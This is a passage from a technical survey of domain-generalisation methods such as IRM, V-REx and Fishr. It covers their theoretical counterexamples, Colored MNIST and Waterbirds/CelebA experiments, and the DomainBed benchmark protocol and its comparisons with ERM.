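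Two training environments are enough for IRM on Colored MNIST because colour is the only spurious feature. But nobody knows how many spurious dimensions a collection of photographs has, so practitioners can't use the theorem to work out whether three or four environments are enough.

### A predictor that changes its behaviour on unfamiliar data

The nonlinear result does not require a particular relation between $m$ and $d_s$. Rosenfeld and colleagues build a predictor by drawing a ball around each training mean $\mu_e$ and around its opposite $-\mu_e$ in the space of spurious features. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the stable features. Outside, it outputs all the features, and the classifier weights them as ERM would.

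With unit variances and balls of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_s}$, for any $\epsilon > 1$, the fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

$$p = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{d_s}{8}\,\min\big(\epsilon-1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2\big)\right).$$

For $d_s = 100$ and $\epsilon = 2$, the balls have a radius of about 14, and at most four training examples in a million fall outside them. The IRM penalty shrinks in proportion to $p^2$, while using the spurious features outside the balls can lower the risk by an amount proportional to $p$. When $p$ is small, the constructed predictor can therefore have a lower objective than the optimal invariant one. The number of samples needed to tell the two predictors apart grows exponentially with $d_s$.

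At test time, however, if the new environment's mean is 20 units from the centre of every ball, its examples typically lie about 22 units from each centre, so nearly all of them are outside the balls and receive ERM's prediction. If the spurious correlations are also strong and reversed, the error rate can exceed 97%, assuming that ERM's weights on the spurious features work reasonably well in every training environment.

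The proofs cover a limited list of alternatives to IRM:

- In the linear case, the results carry over to an objective by Alexis Bellot and Mihaela van der Schaar, whose penalty is zero whenever IRM's condition holds.
- For V-REx, the extension of the first linear theorem needs the spurious features to have the same variance in every environment, as they do in the example above. An extension of the second theorem drops this requirement but measures risk by the error rate, not by the cross-entropy that training uses.
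- In the nonlinear case, the constructed predictor's error rates differ by at most $p$ between environments, so their variance is at most $p^2/4$ and the V-REx penalty on error rates is tiny as well.

For other objectives, Rosenfeld and colleagues say only that the same argument gives similar results. Their paper predates Fishr and proves nothing about it.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) object that the nonlinear example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where the training data lie. They cite Kartik Ahuja and colleagues' argument that IRM can improve on ERM only when the environments overlap substantially. Colored MNIST supports the objection because its training and test images contain the same digits in the same two colours, which leaves no unfamiliar colours on which a predictor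 could switch to a different rule.

Colored MNIST is also a counterexample to Rosenfeld and colleagues' broader conclusion that ERM should do as well as IRM once the training environments cover the space of spurious features. All four combinations of shape and colour occur in training, yet ERM fails at test time. For a version that uses half the squared error as the loss, Kamath and colleagues calculate a test loss of 0.985 for ERM and 0.375 for IRM, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero. The nonlinear theorem is therefore more worrying for diversity shift than for correlation shift. It also proves only that a bad predictor with a good objective value exists, not that gradient descent finds it.

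### What IRMv1's scale test misses

Kamath and colleagues give their own counterexample, which doesn't depend on separated environments. They reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, shape and colour. Shape is wrong with probability $\alpha$ in every environment, while the probability that colour is wrong varies. They set $\alpha = 0.1$, so shape is now the better guide. Colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test.

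The example separates the full IRM condition from its practical version. The full condition allows any classifier on top of the representation. The practical version, here called linear IRM, allows only a change of scale. IRMv1 approaches linear IRM as $\lambda$ grows. In the table, a prediction of 1 means full confidence in the label that the shape indicates, and the loss is half the squared error.

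| | ERM | Full IRM | Linear IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction when colour agrees with shape | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Prediction when colour contradicts shape | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss, colour wrong 20% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss, colour wrong 25% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss at test, colour wrong 90% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM depends on colour more than ERM does, and it has the highest test loss of the three. This harms the predictors' confidence but not their accuracy, because their predicted labels still depend on shape, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment.

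The cause is a short calculation. Let $a$ be the prediction when colour and shape agree and $b$ the prediction when they don't. Rescaling can't lower the squared error in an environment if the average of the squared prediction equals the average of the prediction times the label. Both averages are linear in colour's error rate, so if they are equal in two environments, they are equal in all of them. This happens when $a = b = 0.8$, when both are zero, and in two further cases that satisfy

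$$a + b = \frac{1}{1-2\alpha} = 1.25 .$$

One of these is the linear IRM predictor, with values 0.96 and 0.29. Adding training environments doesn't rule it out, because it passes the scale test in every environment of this family. It also has the lowest training loss of the four when colour is wrong less than about 28% of the time on average. It fails the full condition because the probability of the label given each of its predictions changes with the environment.

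The two extra solutions exist only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.146 or above 0.854. The original Colored MNIST has $\alpha = 0.25$, so the standard test did not reveal the problem.

A penalty on risk differences would be nonzero for this predictor, because its training losses are 0.151 and 0.167. If the losses must be exactly equal, the best predictor of this symmetric form uses shape alone. The example therefore counts against IRMv1 but not against V-REx.

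Kamath and colleagues also trained small neural networks on images with these noise levels, 100 times per method with random hyperparameters. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original Colored MNIST, but the two had about the same test loss on the new version. The predicted disadvantage of IRMv1 was clearer with a network that processed the greyscale image and the colour separately.

The full IRM condition gives the right answer here and only the relaxation fails, but no practical algorithm solves the full problem, so this doesn't help anyone who has to train a network. Kamath and colleagues also prove a positive result for the full condition. If the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the data distribution depends analytically on some parameters (so that its behaviour in a small region determines it everywhere), almost any two environments suffice to identify all the invariant predictors.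 Continuity isn't enough, since a continuous family can change direction outside the training range. For linear IRM, their proof needs uncountably many training environments.

### Losses that vary and samples that are finite

Even the full condition can select the wrong predictor. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features $X_1$ and $X_2$ each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the expected label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. Both features are therefore invariant, but no predictor that combines them is. The environments differ in the probability that $X_2$ is zero, which is $\tfrac13 + 2\theta$ for some $\theta$ between −1/6 and 1/3.

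Predicting $0.3X_1$ gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and predicting $0.3X_2$ gives $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects $X_2$. In a new environment with $\theta$ near 1/3, $X_2$ is almost always zero, and the loss is close to 0.5, the loss from always predicting zero.

V-REx can choose $X_1$ here because the loss from $X_1$ never varies, but only if the penalty weight $\beta$ is very large. For training environments with $\theta = -0.1$ and $\theta = -0.05$, the losses from $X_2$ are 0.461 and 0.4655. Their variance is so small that $\beta$ must exceed about 1,300 for $X_1$ to have the lower objective. Requiring the features and labels to have the same joint distribution in every environment would also exclude $X_2$, but no features can meet that requirement when the label frequencies differ.

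Finite data cause a further problem, because measured correlations are never exactly equal. Kamath and colleagues imitate sampling error by slightly shifting the noise rates in three environments. Originally, shape mispredicts the label 25% of the time in every environment, and colour does so 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. They change the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% for shape and 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2% for colour. Linear IRM finds the predictor that uses shape when the rates are exact, but predicts zero for every input when they are shifted.

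IRMv1 is less fragile because $\lambda$ is finite. In this example, its solution is almost the same on the exact and shifted rates when $\lambda$ is small, but drops abruptly to zero on the shifted rates as $\lambda$ grows. Kamath and colleagues think that raising $\lambda$ only as the amount of data grows may recover the right solution in the limit, but there is no established rule for choosing $\lambda$ on a dataset of a given size.

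### Unequal noise

Unequal noise, which misled V-REx in the earlier regression example, can also mislead IRMv1 and Fishr in classification. Suppose that shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in environment A and 90% in environment B, perhaps because A's labellers made more mistakes. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in both environments, but only 10% at test. The table compares a predictor that uses only shape with one that uses only colour, each with the confidence that best fits the pooled data.

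| | Shape, 82.5% confident | Colour, 80% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in A | 0.580 | 0.500 |
| Risk in B | 0.347 | 0.500 |
| Average risk | 0.464 | 0.500 |
| Variance of risks | 0.0135 | 0 |
| Mean squared error in A | 0.193 | 0.160 |
| Mean squared error in B | 0.096 | 0.160 |

ERM selects the shape predictor because its average risk is lower. Under V-REx, the colour predictor has the lower objective value once $\beta$ exceeds about 2.7. A shape predictor can reduce the variance of its risk by becoming less confident, which raises the threshold to about 3.4. Above that threshold, the colour predictor has a lower objective value than any predictor based on shape alone, yet it is wrong on 90% of test examples. At $\beta = 100$, a network that combines the two features gives shape only about a quarter of the weight it gives colour, so its prediction matches the colour predictor's whenever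 the features disagree.

Fishr has the same problem in the part of its penalty for the classifier's bias, which compares mean squared errors between environments. These errors differ by almost 0.1 for the shape predictor but are equal for the colour predictor. If the shape predictor keeps its 82.5% confidence, this part of the penalty is enough to give the colour predictor the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 15.

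*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* argues that IRM has the advantage when some environments are inherently harder, since IRM requires only that the expected label, given the features, match across environments. This condition holds in the regression example, where extra noise in the target leaves its expected value unchanged. Flipping labels does change the expected value. In the shape and colour example, shape indicates the correct label with probability 75% in A and 90% in B, so it fails IRM's condition too. With the confidences in the table, colour has a lower IRMv1 objective than shape once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.7.

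Yet in both environments, the best prediction from shape is the label that shape indicates. Only the probability that this label is correct differs, and the penalties respond to that probability. One possible fix is to subtract the lowest risk achievable from shape in each environment before comparing risks, which would leave nearly equal remainders of 0.018 and 0.022. But this requires knowing how noisy the labels are given a feature that the method has not yet identified.

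### Flat minima and conflicting gradients

Other methods try to improve generalisation by finding flat minima. Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, ask whether flatness also makes the environments agree. They assume that the training and test environments come from the same random source, and they take the weights that minimise the average training risk and add random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected excess of the average risk over its minimum is then approximately

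$$\frac{1}{2m}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma_g\big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\bar H),$$

where $\bar H$ is the average Hessian at the optimum, $\Sigma_g$ is the covariance of the gradient means across environments, and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term measures disagreement between environments and the second measures sharpness. The Hessian appears inverted in one and not in the other.

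Their counterexample uses quadratic losses, and a single weight $\theta$ is enough to show the idea. Let each environment have the loss $\tfrac12 h\theta^2 + b\theta$, where $b$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where its curvature is $h$ and the environments' gradients are +1 and −1. The sharpness is $h$ and the disagreement $1/h$:

| | Sharpness | Disagreement | Distance from 0 to each environment's own optimum |
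|---|---|---|---|
| $h = 0.01$ | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| $h = 100$ | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the flat loss, the environments' optima are so far apart that training on only three environments gives an expected excess risk of about 17. With the sharp loss, the optima nearly coincide, but adding noise of variance 1 to the weight raises the risk by 50. In the general version, the curvature and the gradients can take any values independently of each other.

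Every environment in the example has the same Hessian, so a penalty on Hessian differences is zero for both values of $h$. When the two kinds of environment are equally common, IGA's penalty is 1 for both values, even though the disagreement term differs by a factor of 10,000. No conclusion about Fishr follows from the example, because it does not specify gradients for individual data points.

Ballas and Diou acknowledge that an argument about quadratic losses is not a guarantee for deep networks. Their decomposition also needs positive curvature in every direction at the optimum, which large networks often lack.

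The paper uses the result to motivate SAGE, a method that probes the loss around the current weights to find flat regions and adds random noise to the update when the environments' gradients conflict. It doesn't prove that either component reduces its term in the decomposition. On OfficeHome, SAGE reached 87.1%, compared with 86.8% without the noise and 86.3% without its modified probing step. These small differences only weakly support the claim that both properties are necessary in practice. Over five DomainBed datasets, SAGE averaged 78.9% and ERM 75.5%, but the figures for the competing methods come from an earlier paper, so some of the gap may reflect differences in set-up.

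### When pooled training is enough

In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) build their theory on the best decision, which the unequal-noise example separated from the label probabilities. They ask when a model can gain from metadata, meaning information about the test environment available alongside the input, such as the age of the person who labelled a sentence.

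If one rule based on the input alone gives the best decision in every environment, metadata can't lower the minimum error rate, and ERM on the pooled data can reach that minimum with a flexible enough model. Zhu and colleagues think most image benchmarks meet this condition, which would explain why ERM is so hard to beat on them. For example, a dog has the same label in a photograph and in a sketch. The condition also holds if the environments' inputs never overlap, because the input then determines the environment.

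Under posterior drift, the best decision for the same input changes with the environment. Suppose half of all annotators label a certain kind of sentence positive 90% of the time, and the other half label it positive 10% of the time. A model given only the sentence is wrong half the time whatever it predicts, but its error rate can fall to 10% if it is also given the annotator's group.

The general theorem bounds this gain. The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, given the input and the metadata. The gain is at most the probability that the best decisions with and without metadata disagree. It is at least the average margin, counting the margin as zero where the decisions agree. In the example, the margin is 0.8 and the decisions disagree half the time, so the bounds are 0.4 and 0.5, and the actual gain is 0.4.

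The lower bound applies to every predictor that uses only the input, including one trained with an invariance penalty. But it bounds only the average error over environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments. IRM and V-REx are meant for environments that may be more extreme than any seen in training, and a defender of these methods can accept a higher average error in exchange for protection against large errors in those environments.

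Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on sentences with sentiment labels from 1,481 annotators, who disagreed about 40% of the time. Pooled ERM reached 49.1% accuracy, IRM 48.1% and CORAL 48.4%. Adding the annotator's demographic profile to the ERM model's input raised accuracy to 90.5%. That gain is surprisingly large for facts such as age and the region where someone grew up, especially as D3G, which also uses metadata, reached only 54.2%. Label information leaking through the profiles could produce the same pattern, so the result needs an independent check.

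The gains elsewhere were modest. On Amazon reviews, the task is to predict a star rating, and the metadata are other reviews by the same person. Accuracy rose from 72.2% (±1.1 points) to 73.4%. On PACS, the theory predicts no gain for a sufficiently flexible model. Adding a short description of the image style raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small pretrained network (DINOv2) and from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large one.

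## Controlled experiments with known spurious features

In a controlled experiment, researchers know which feature is spurious because they build it into the data or label it themselves. They rarely know this with real photographs, so a rise in test accuracy doesn't show what a penalty has changed.

### Colored MNIST with settings tuned for IRM

Ramé and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on Colored MNIST with ERM, IRM, V-REx and three variants of Fishr, which apply the penalty to all the weights, to the classifier alone, or to the layers before the classifier. They ran each method 10 times with the hyperparameters that IRM's developers had found for IRM in a search of 50 settings. The last column gives the accuracy on test digits without colour.

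| Method | Training | Test | Greyscale test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, classifier only | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, earlier layers only | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% |

A model that recognises every digit and ignores colour would score 75% in every column. ERM has the highest greyscale accuracy, so its network recognises shapes at least as well as the others. It fails on the coloured test images because it gives colour more weight than shape.

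The training and test accuracies also give a rough estimate of how each model uses colour. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. If a model's accuracies on agreeing and contradicting images each stay the same from training to test, the overall training and test accuracies determine both. For V-REx, they are about 73% when colour agrees with the label and 67% when it contradicts it. For classifier-only Fishr, they are 71% and 69%.

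The variant with the best test score, by contrast, is less accurate when colour agrees with the label (64%) than when it contradicts it (75%). It seems to have learned to use colour backwards, which helps only because the test environment also reverses the colours. If colour agreed with the label half the time, IRM would score 68% by the same estimate, and V-REx and all the Fishr variants would score 69% or 70%. These figures are approximate because some training accuracy may come from memorised examples, but the methods seem to differ less than their test scores do.

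All three methods use settings chosen for IRM, including a penalty weight of about 91,000, although their penalties have different scales. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain why V-REx and Fishr beat IRM, but the gap between V-REx and Fishr might change if each had its own settings.

All the penalised runs keep the penalty weight small for the first 190 of 501 passes through the data. In the Fishr run that Ramé and colleagues plotted, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose once the weight jumped. Since a network trained with ERM can already recognise shapes, the penalty may mainly reduce the network's reliance on colour rather than teach it a new feature. The result would then depend on what the network has learned before the penalty weight jumps.

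### Without label flipping

The original design flips 25% of the labels, which makes colour a better guide than shape in training. Ramé and colleagues repeated the experiment without the flips, so shape predicts the label perfectly.

| Method | Training | Test | Greyscale test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.0% | 91.8% | 95.0% |
| IRM | 96.4% | 82.2% | 92.6% |
| V-REx | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Fishr, all weights | 97.9% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
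| Fishr, classifier only | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Fishr, earlier layers only | 97.9% | 93.5% | 94.8% |

V-REx's lead over ERM shrinks from 53 points to 3.5, even though the correlation between colour and label is as strong as before in training and still reverses at test. The large gains on the standard version therefore depend on the label noise.

IRM now does worse than ERM. Ramé and colleagues link this to an earlier finding by Kartik Ahuja and colleagues that IRM fails when the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly. However, the hyperparameters still come from the noisy version, so a new search might improve IRM's score.

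V-REx and classifier-only Fishr perform almost identically in all three columns. This fits the derivation in which the bias part of Fishr's penalty is V-REx with squared error.

### The four-feature linear test

Ramé and colleagues also tested Fishr on the four-feature dataset from Shi and colleagues, where ERM relies on spurious features and its accuracy falls to 57% in a new environment. Fishr matched Fish, with 93% in both training and test. The model is a logistic regression, so its weights reveal what it relies on:

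| Method | Invariant feature | Each training environment's own feature | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.8 | 3.3 | −2.7 |
| Fish | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Fishr | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

Fishr doesn't remove the spurious features, since each still has more than half the weight of the invariant one. The accuracy improves because the invariant feature alone is now enough for the model to predict label 1, with a score of 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. With ERM, the same example lies almost on the decision boundary. (The rounded weights put it slightly on the side of label 1, although the reported 57% requires label 0.)

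Fishr's objective probably does not explain this success. The two training environments mirror each other, so the gradient variances for the bias and the invariant feature are the same in both. The penalty comes only from the features specific to each environment, which are always off in the other. At the published weights, this penalty is about 20 times smaller for ERM than for Fishr, because ERM is more confident on the examples with these features. ERM's average training loss is also lower, at about 0.12 compared with 0.37. ERM's weights therefore have a lower Fishr objective than Fishr's own weights at any $\lambda$. Fishr's result must depend on the course of training, such as when it stopped, and longer training could lead back towards ERM's solution.

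### DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST

DomainBed uses a convolutional network, much smaller batches and a random search over 20 settings for each method. It also holds out each of the three environments in turn, with colour agreeing with the label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time. The standard test corresponds to holding out the 10% environment, where colour is reversed. Ramé and colleagues report these accuracies on it, for versions with a warm-up period and penalties on the classifier alone where the method is IGA or Fishr:

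| Method | Test-domain validation | Training-domain validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.7% | 10.0% |
| IGA | 31.8% | 10.1% |
| IGA with moving average | 50.0% | 10.1% |
| V-REx | 55.2% | 10.2% |
| V-REx with moving average | 59.9% | 9.8% |
| Fishr | 34.0% | 10.1% |
| Fishr with moving average | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Fishr and IGA together, with moving average | 66.3% | 10.1% |

Without the moving average, Fishr scores only about five points above ERM, with a standard error of 4.5 points. Leaving out the warm-up as well lowers its score to 29.5%. With the moving average, Fishr does much better, but no better than V-REx with a moving average. Matching gradient means and variances together gives the highest score, although its standard error is 2.9 points.

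Ramé and colleagues suggest that the moving average helps when batches are too small to reveal slight differences between environments. A calculation for the 85% confident colour model supports this. Its risks in the two training environments differ by 0.17. With 64 examples from each environment, DomainBed's default, the standard error of the measured difference is 0.11. With eight, the smallest batch size in the search, it is 0.31, which is larger than the difference itself. If the weights change slowly, a moving average with $\gamma = 0.95$ reduces the standard error at the default batch size to about 0.02.

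The moving average improves Fishr by 25 points but V-REx by only five. Noise alone doesn't explain this difference, because the bias part of Fishr's penalty has no more noise relative to its signal than the V-REx penalty does. The moving average also makes Fishr's penalty stronger, which may account for some of the difference.

Only the reversed environment is a hard test. When training includes it, colour agrees with the label in about half the training examples, so ERM learns shape. Its accuracy is 71.8% on the 90% environment and 72.9% on the 80% environment, close to the 75% ceiling for shape.

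An average over the three environments can therefore hide a method's reliance on colour. Under test-domain validation, SAND-mask averages 62.3% and ERM 57.8%, but SAND-mask reaches only 31.6% on the reversed environment. Most of its advantage comes from scoring 79.9% on the 90% environment, which it could not do without using colour. Fishr averages 68.8%, compared with 67.0% for V-REx as usually run and 68.6% for V-REx with a moving average. Fishr's gain over ERM is 11 points in Ramé and colleagues' results but 7.5 points in those of Chen and colleagues, who report averages of 54.5% for ERM, 62.0% for Fishr and 62.5% for their own method, CMA.

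### Why training-domain validation selects colour

Every method in the table scores about 10% under training-domain validation because models that ignore colour have about 10 points lower validation accuracy and are not selected. This excludes any model in the search that does well on the reversed environment, though the search may contain one.

Test-domain validation raises ERM's accuracy from 10.0% to 28.7%, so choosing among ordinary training runs also helps. Fishr still scores 30 points higher than ERM, which shows that the penalty contributes something beyond selection.

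Ramé and colleagues defend test-domain validation as more realistic, because users would label some examples from a new environment before deploying a model there. The argument has some force on this dataset, since a few dozen labels would be enough to distinguish a model with 10% accuracy from one with 59%. But a user who learned from those labels that the ERM model was right 10% of the time could do something much simpler and reverse its predictions. Because the task has only two classes, this would give 90% accuracy, well above the ceiling for any model that ignores colour.

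### The effect of label noise

*Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) examines why label noise hurts ERM so much. It analyses a linear classifier with far more weights than training examples. The inputs contain invariant features, spurious features and many irrelevant features, which the classifier can use to memorise individual examples. Before the noise, the invariant features predict every label correctly, and the spurious features agree with the label with probability $\gamma$. Noise then flips each label with probability $\eta$.

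A classifier that uses the invariant features must memorise the flipped examples, which are a fraction $\eta$ of the data. One that uses the spurious features must memorise every example on which they disagree with the flipped label, a fraction

$$1-\gamma+(2\gamma-1)\eta.$$

With 1,000 examples, $\gamma = 0.85$ and no noise, the invariant classifier memorises no examples and the spurious one memorises 150. With 25% noise, they memorise 250 and 325. Noise increases both numbers but halves the invariant classifier's advantage, from 150 examples to 75.

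This matters because gradient descent on separable data tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorised example adds roughly the same amount, $C$, to the sum of squared weights. Let $a^2$ be the sum of squared weights that the invariant classifier needs for the invariant features, and $b^2$ the sum that the spurious classifier needs for the spurious ones. With $n$ examples, the spurious classifier has smaller weights overall if

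$$a^2-b^2 \ge n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C .$$

More noise or a stronger spurious correlation makes this condition easier to meet, while more data makes it harder. In simulations with 1,000 examples, $\gamma = 0.99$ and no noise, ERM was almost perfect on the minority of examples that contradict the spurious correlation. Its error on them rose steeply as Qiao and Low added noise and fell again when they added data.

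The theorem compares only two pure strategies, and a classifier that mixes the features can have smaller weights than either. The theorem also requires the spurious features to be easier to use, since otherwise $a^2 - b^2$ would be negative. Standard Colored MNIST is harder for ERM than this analysis implies, because the colour is based on the label after flipping. With 1,000 training images, a colour classifier must memorise 150 and a shape classifier 250.

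Qiao and Low argue that IRM and V-REx resist memorisation. In V-REx, memorising examples lowers the risk of their environment, and once that risk is far enough below average, training reverses its steps there. For IRMv1, they write the gradient on one example as the ERM gradient times a factor. For an example with label 1, score $\phi$ and predicted probability $\sigma$ for that label, the factor is

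$$1+2\lambda\phi\,(1-\sigma)(\phi\sigma-1).$$

At $\lambda = 100$, this factor is negative when the model's confidence is between about 50% and 78%, so training pushes the confidence back down. Above 78%, the factor exceeds 1 and training raises the confidence faster than ERM would. An example can still cross the range where the factor is negative, and Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by most of the data move examples past it. The calculation treats one example as an environment, whereas the real penalty averages the derivatives within an environment before squaring them.

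Their experiments on Colored MNIST agree with the general claim. They varied the level of label noise within DomainBed's framework and selected models using data from the test distribution. ERM was competitive with almost no noise, but as noise increased, its accuracy fell much faster than that of IRM and V-REx, and it memorised more of the flipped labels. When they trained four times as long with 25% noise, ERM and group DRO memorised the noisy labels, while IRM and V-REx with strong penalties largely did not.

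### Real images with a known spurious feature

Qiao and Low also ran tests on two image datasets where the spurious feature is known. The task in Waterbirds is to distinguish waterbirds, most of which appear on water, from landbirds, most of which appear on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to predict whether a person has blond hair, which is rare among the men. The label and the spurious feature divide each dataset into four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four.

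They divided each dataset into environments in two ways. In one version, each group is an environment, which assumes that the researcher knows the spurious feature. In the other, two environments contain all four groups, but one has twice as many minority examples as the other. The worst-group accuracies, with and without 10% label noise, were:

| Dataset and environments | Noise | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
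|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, two mixed | 0% | 81.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| Waterbirds, two mixed | 10% | 64.6% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| CelebA, two mixed | 0% | 71.7% | 75.4% | 73.9% |
| CelebA, two mixed | 10% | 65.4% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Waterbirds, one per group | 0% | 86.7% | 87.0% | 87.4% |
| Waterbirds, one per group | 10% | 61.4% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| CelebA, one per group | 0% | 88.1% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
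| CelebA, one per group | 10% | 63.1% | 59.3% | 60.2% |

Resistance to noise does not appear to be decisive, because IRM and V-REx do not consistently outperform ERM in the noisy rows. V-REx outperforms ERM with mixed environments but does worse when each group is an environment, and IRM is below ERM in all four noisy rows. Many of the differences are also small compared with their standard errors, which reach 4.3 points for IRM on CelebA without noise.

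Qiao and Low suggest several reasons why ERM holds up here. The networks start from pretrained features and need fewer training steps, which leaves less time to memorise noise. The spurious feature may also be harder to learn than colour. In CelebA, for example, gender could be harder to recognise than blond hair.

The mixed environments may also be too similar. The strength of the spurious correlation differs by less than two percentage points between them, compared with 10 points in Colored MNIST. For a model that uses only the spurious feature, the V-REx penalty grows with the square of this difference. If the model were equally confident on both datasets, the penalty would be at least 25 times smaller than on Colored MNIST, so the penalty weight would have to be at least 25 times larger to have the same effect.

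### Linear probes on invariant features

Chen and colleagues tested the penalties with the representation held fixed. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a language dataset where the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another. A pretrained network turned each input into features, and an algorithm called invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR) then transformed them. Under the assumptions of its theory, one classifier is optimal in every environment on the transformed features. Chen and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top, with five random seeds per method. The worst-group accuracies and their standard errors were:

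| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.6% ± 0.2 | 72.2% ± 0.4 | 68.8% ± 0.6 |
| CORAL | 84.9% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.2 | 68.7% ± 0.5 |
| Fishr | 86.1% ± 0.1 | 69.6% ± 1.2 | 71.6% ± 1.2 |
| CMA | 86.2% ± 0.3 | 74.2% ± 0.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

Fishr improves on ERM by 1.5 points on Waterbirds and 2.7 on MultiNLI but is 2.6 points worse on CelebA. The Waterbirds gain is clear, but the other two differences are each only about twice their standard error. CMA outperforms ERM by one to two points on all three datasets.

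Large gains would be surprising in this setting. If one classifier minimises the risk in every environment, it also minimises the average risk, so ERM would find it given enough data. The environments then lack the conflict that separates the methods on Colored MNIST. A penalty can still help if the data are limited or if ISR has not made the features fully invariant. It can also help because the classifier with the lowest average risk need not have the best worst-group accuracy.

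A penalty can also make the classifier worse here. The environments' gradient variances may differ even at the shared optimum, and a strong Fishr penalty would then move the classifier away from it. The CelebA result is consistent with this, since Fishr's average accuracy also fell, from 78.8% to 74.0%. CMA's gradient penalty is zero at a shared optimum, but its Hessian penalty may not be. On CelebA, CMA's average accuracy fell by 0.9 points, while its worst-group accuracy rose by 1.9 points.

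## Image benchmarks: comparisons with ordinary training

With natural images, researchers usually don't know which features are spurious, so they measure a model's accuracy in an environment held out of training. DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, runs this test with the same networks, data and tuning budget for every method.

### DomainBed's protocol

The suite has two digit datasets and five datasets of natural images:

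| Dataset | Environments | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Six rotation angles from 0° to 75° | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product images, real-world images | 15,588 | 65 |
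| TerraIncognita | Four locations of wildlife cameras | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real images, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

Each environment takes a turn as the test environment while the others serve for training. For each turn, the researcher follows these steps:

1. Set aside 20% of every environment for validation.
2. Draw 20 random hyperparameter settings and train a model with each.
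3. Pick one of the 20 models with a validation rule and measure its accuracy on the other 80% of the test environment.
4. Repeat everything three times with new data splits, initial weights and hyperparameter settings.

The published scores are means over the three repeats, with standard errors. A method's overall average weights each dataset equally, so Colored MNIST counts as much as DomainNet. For the natural-image datasets, every method starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It then trains on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the training images in these datasets.

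Besides training-domain and test-domain validation, DomainBed offers leave-one-domain-out validation. For each hyperparameter setting, the researcher trains several models, each without one of the training environments, and tests each model on the environment it missed. The researcher then picks the setting with the best average accuracy and retrains with it on all the training environments. This method needs no data from the test domain and imitates the move to a new environment, but each trial model learns from one fewer environment than the final model.

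### The 2020 result for ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 models to compare 14 methods. They first compared their ERM results with the best published result on each of four datasets. ERM's average accuracy was 81.9%, and the best published results averaged 81.6%, even though these could come from a different method on each dataset.

Part of ERM's success came from using ResNet-50, a larger network than the ResNet-18 used in some earlier studies. ERM averages 63.3% on the five natural-image datasets with ResNet-50 and 58.0% with ResNet-18. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report a smaller gain of 3.7 points because their averages include the two digit datasets, for which they used a different network.

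Methods can also score below their published results when tested under a common protocol. Representation self-challenging (RSC) had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS but reached 85.2% in DomainBed, just below ERM's 85.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say this doesn't refute the earlier work, because a stronger implementation might still beat ERM.

Their best-known conclusion is that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three validation rules. Their figures support this for only two of the rules. CORAL, which matches feature covariances, was the best competitor and led ERM by 0.9 points under training-domain validation and 0.5 under test-domain validation. Under leave-one-domain-out validation, however, CORAL averaged 65.0% and ERM 63.2%, a lead of 1.8 points. They also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level.

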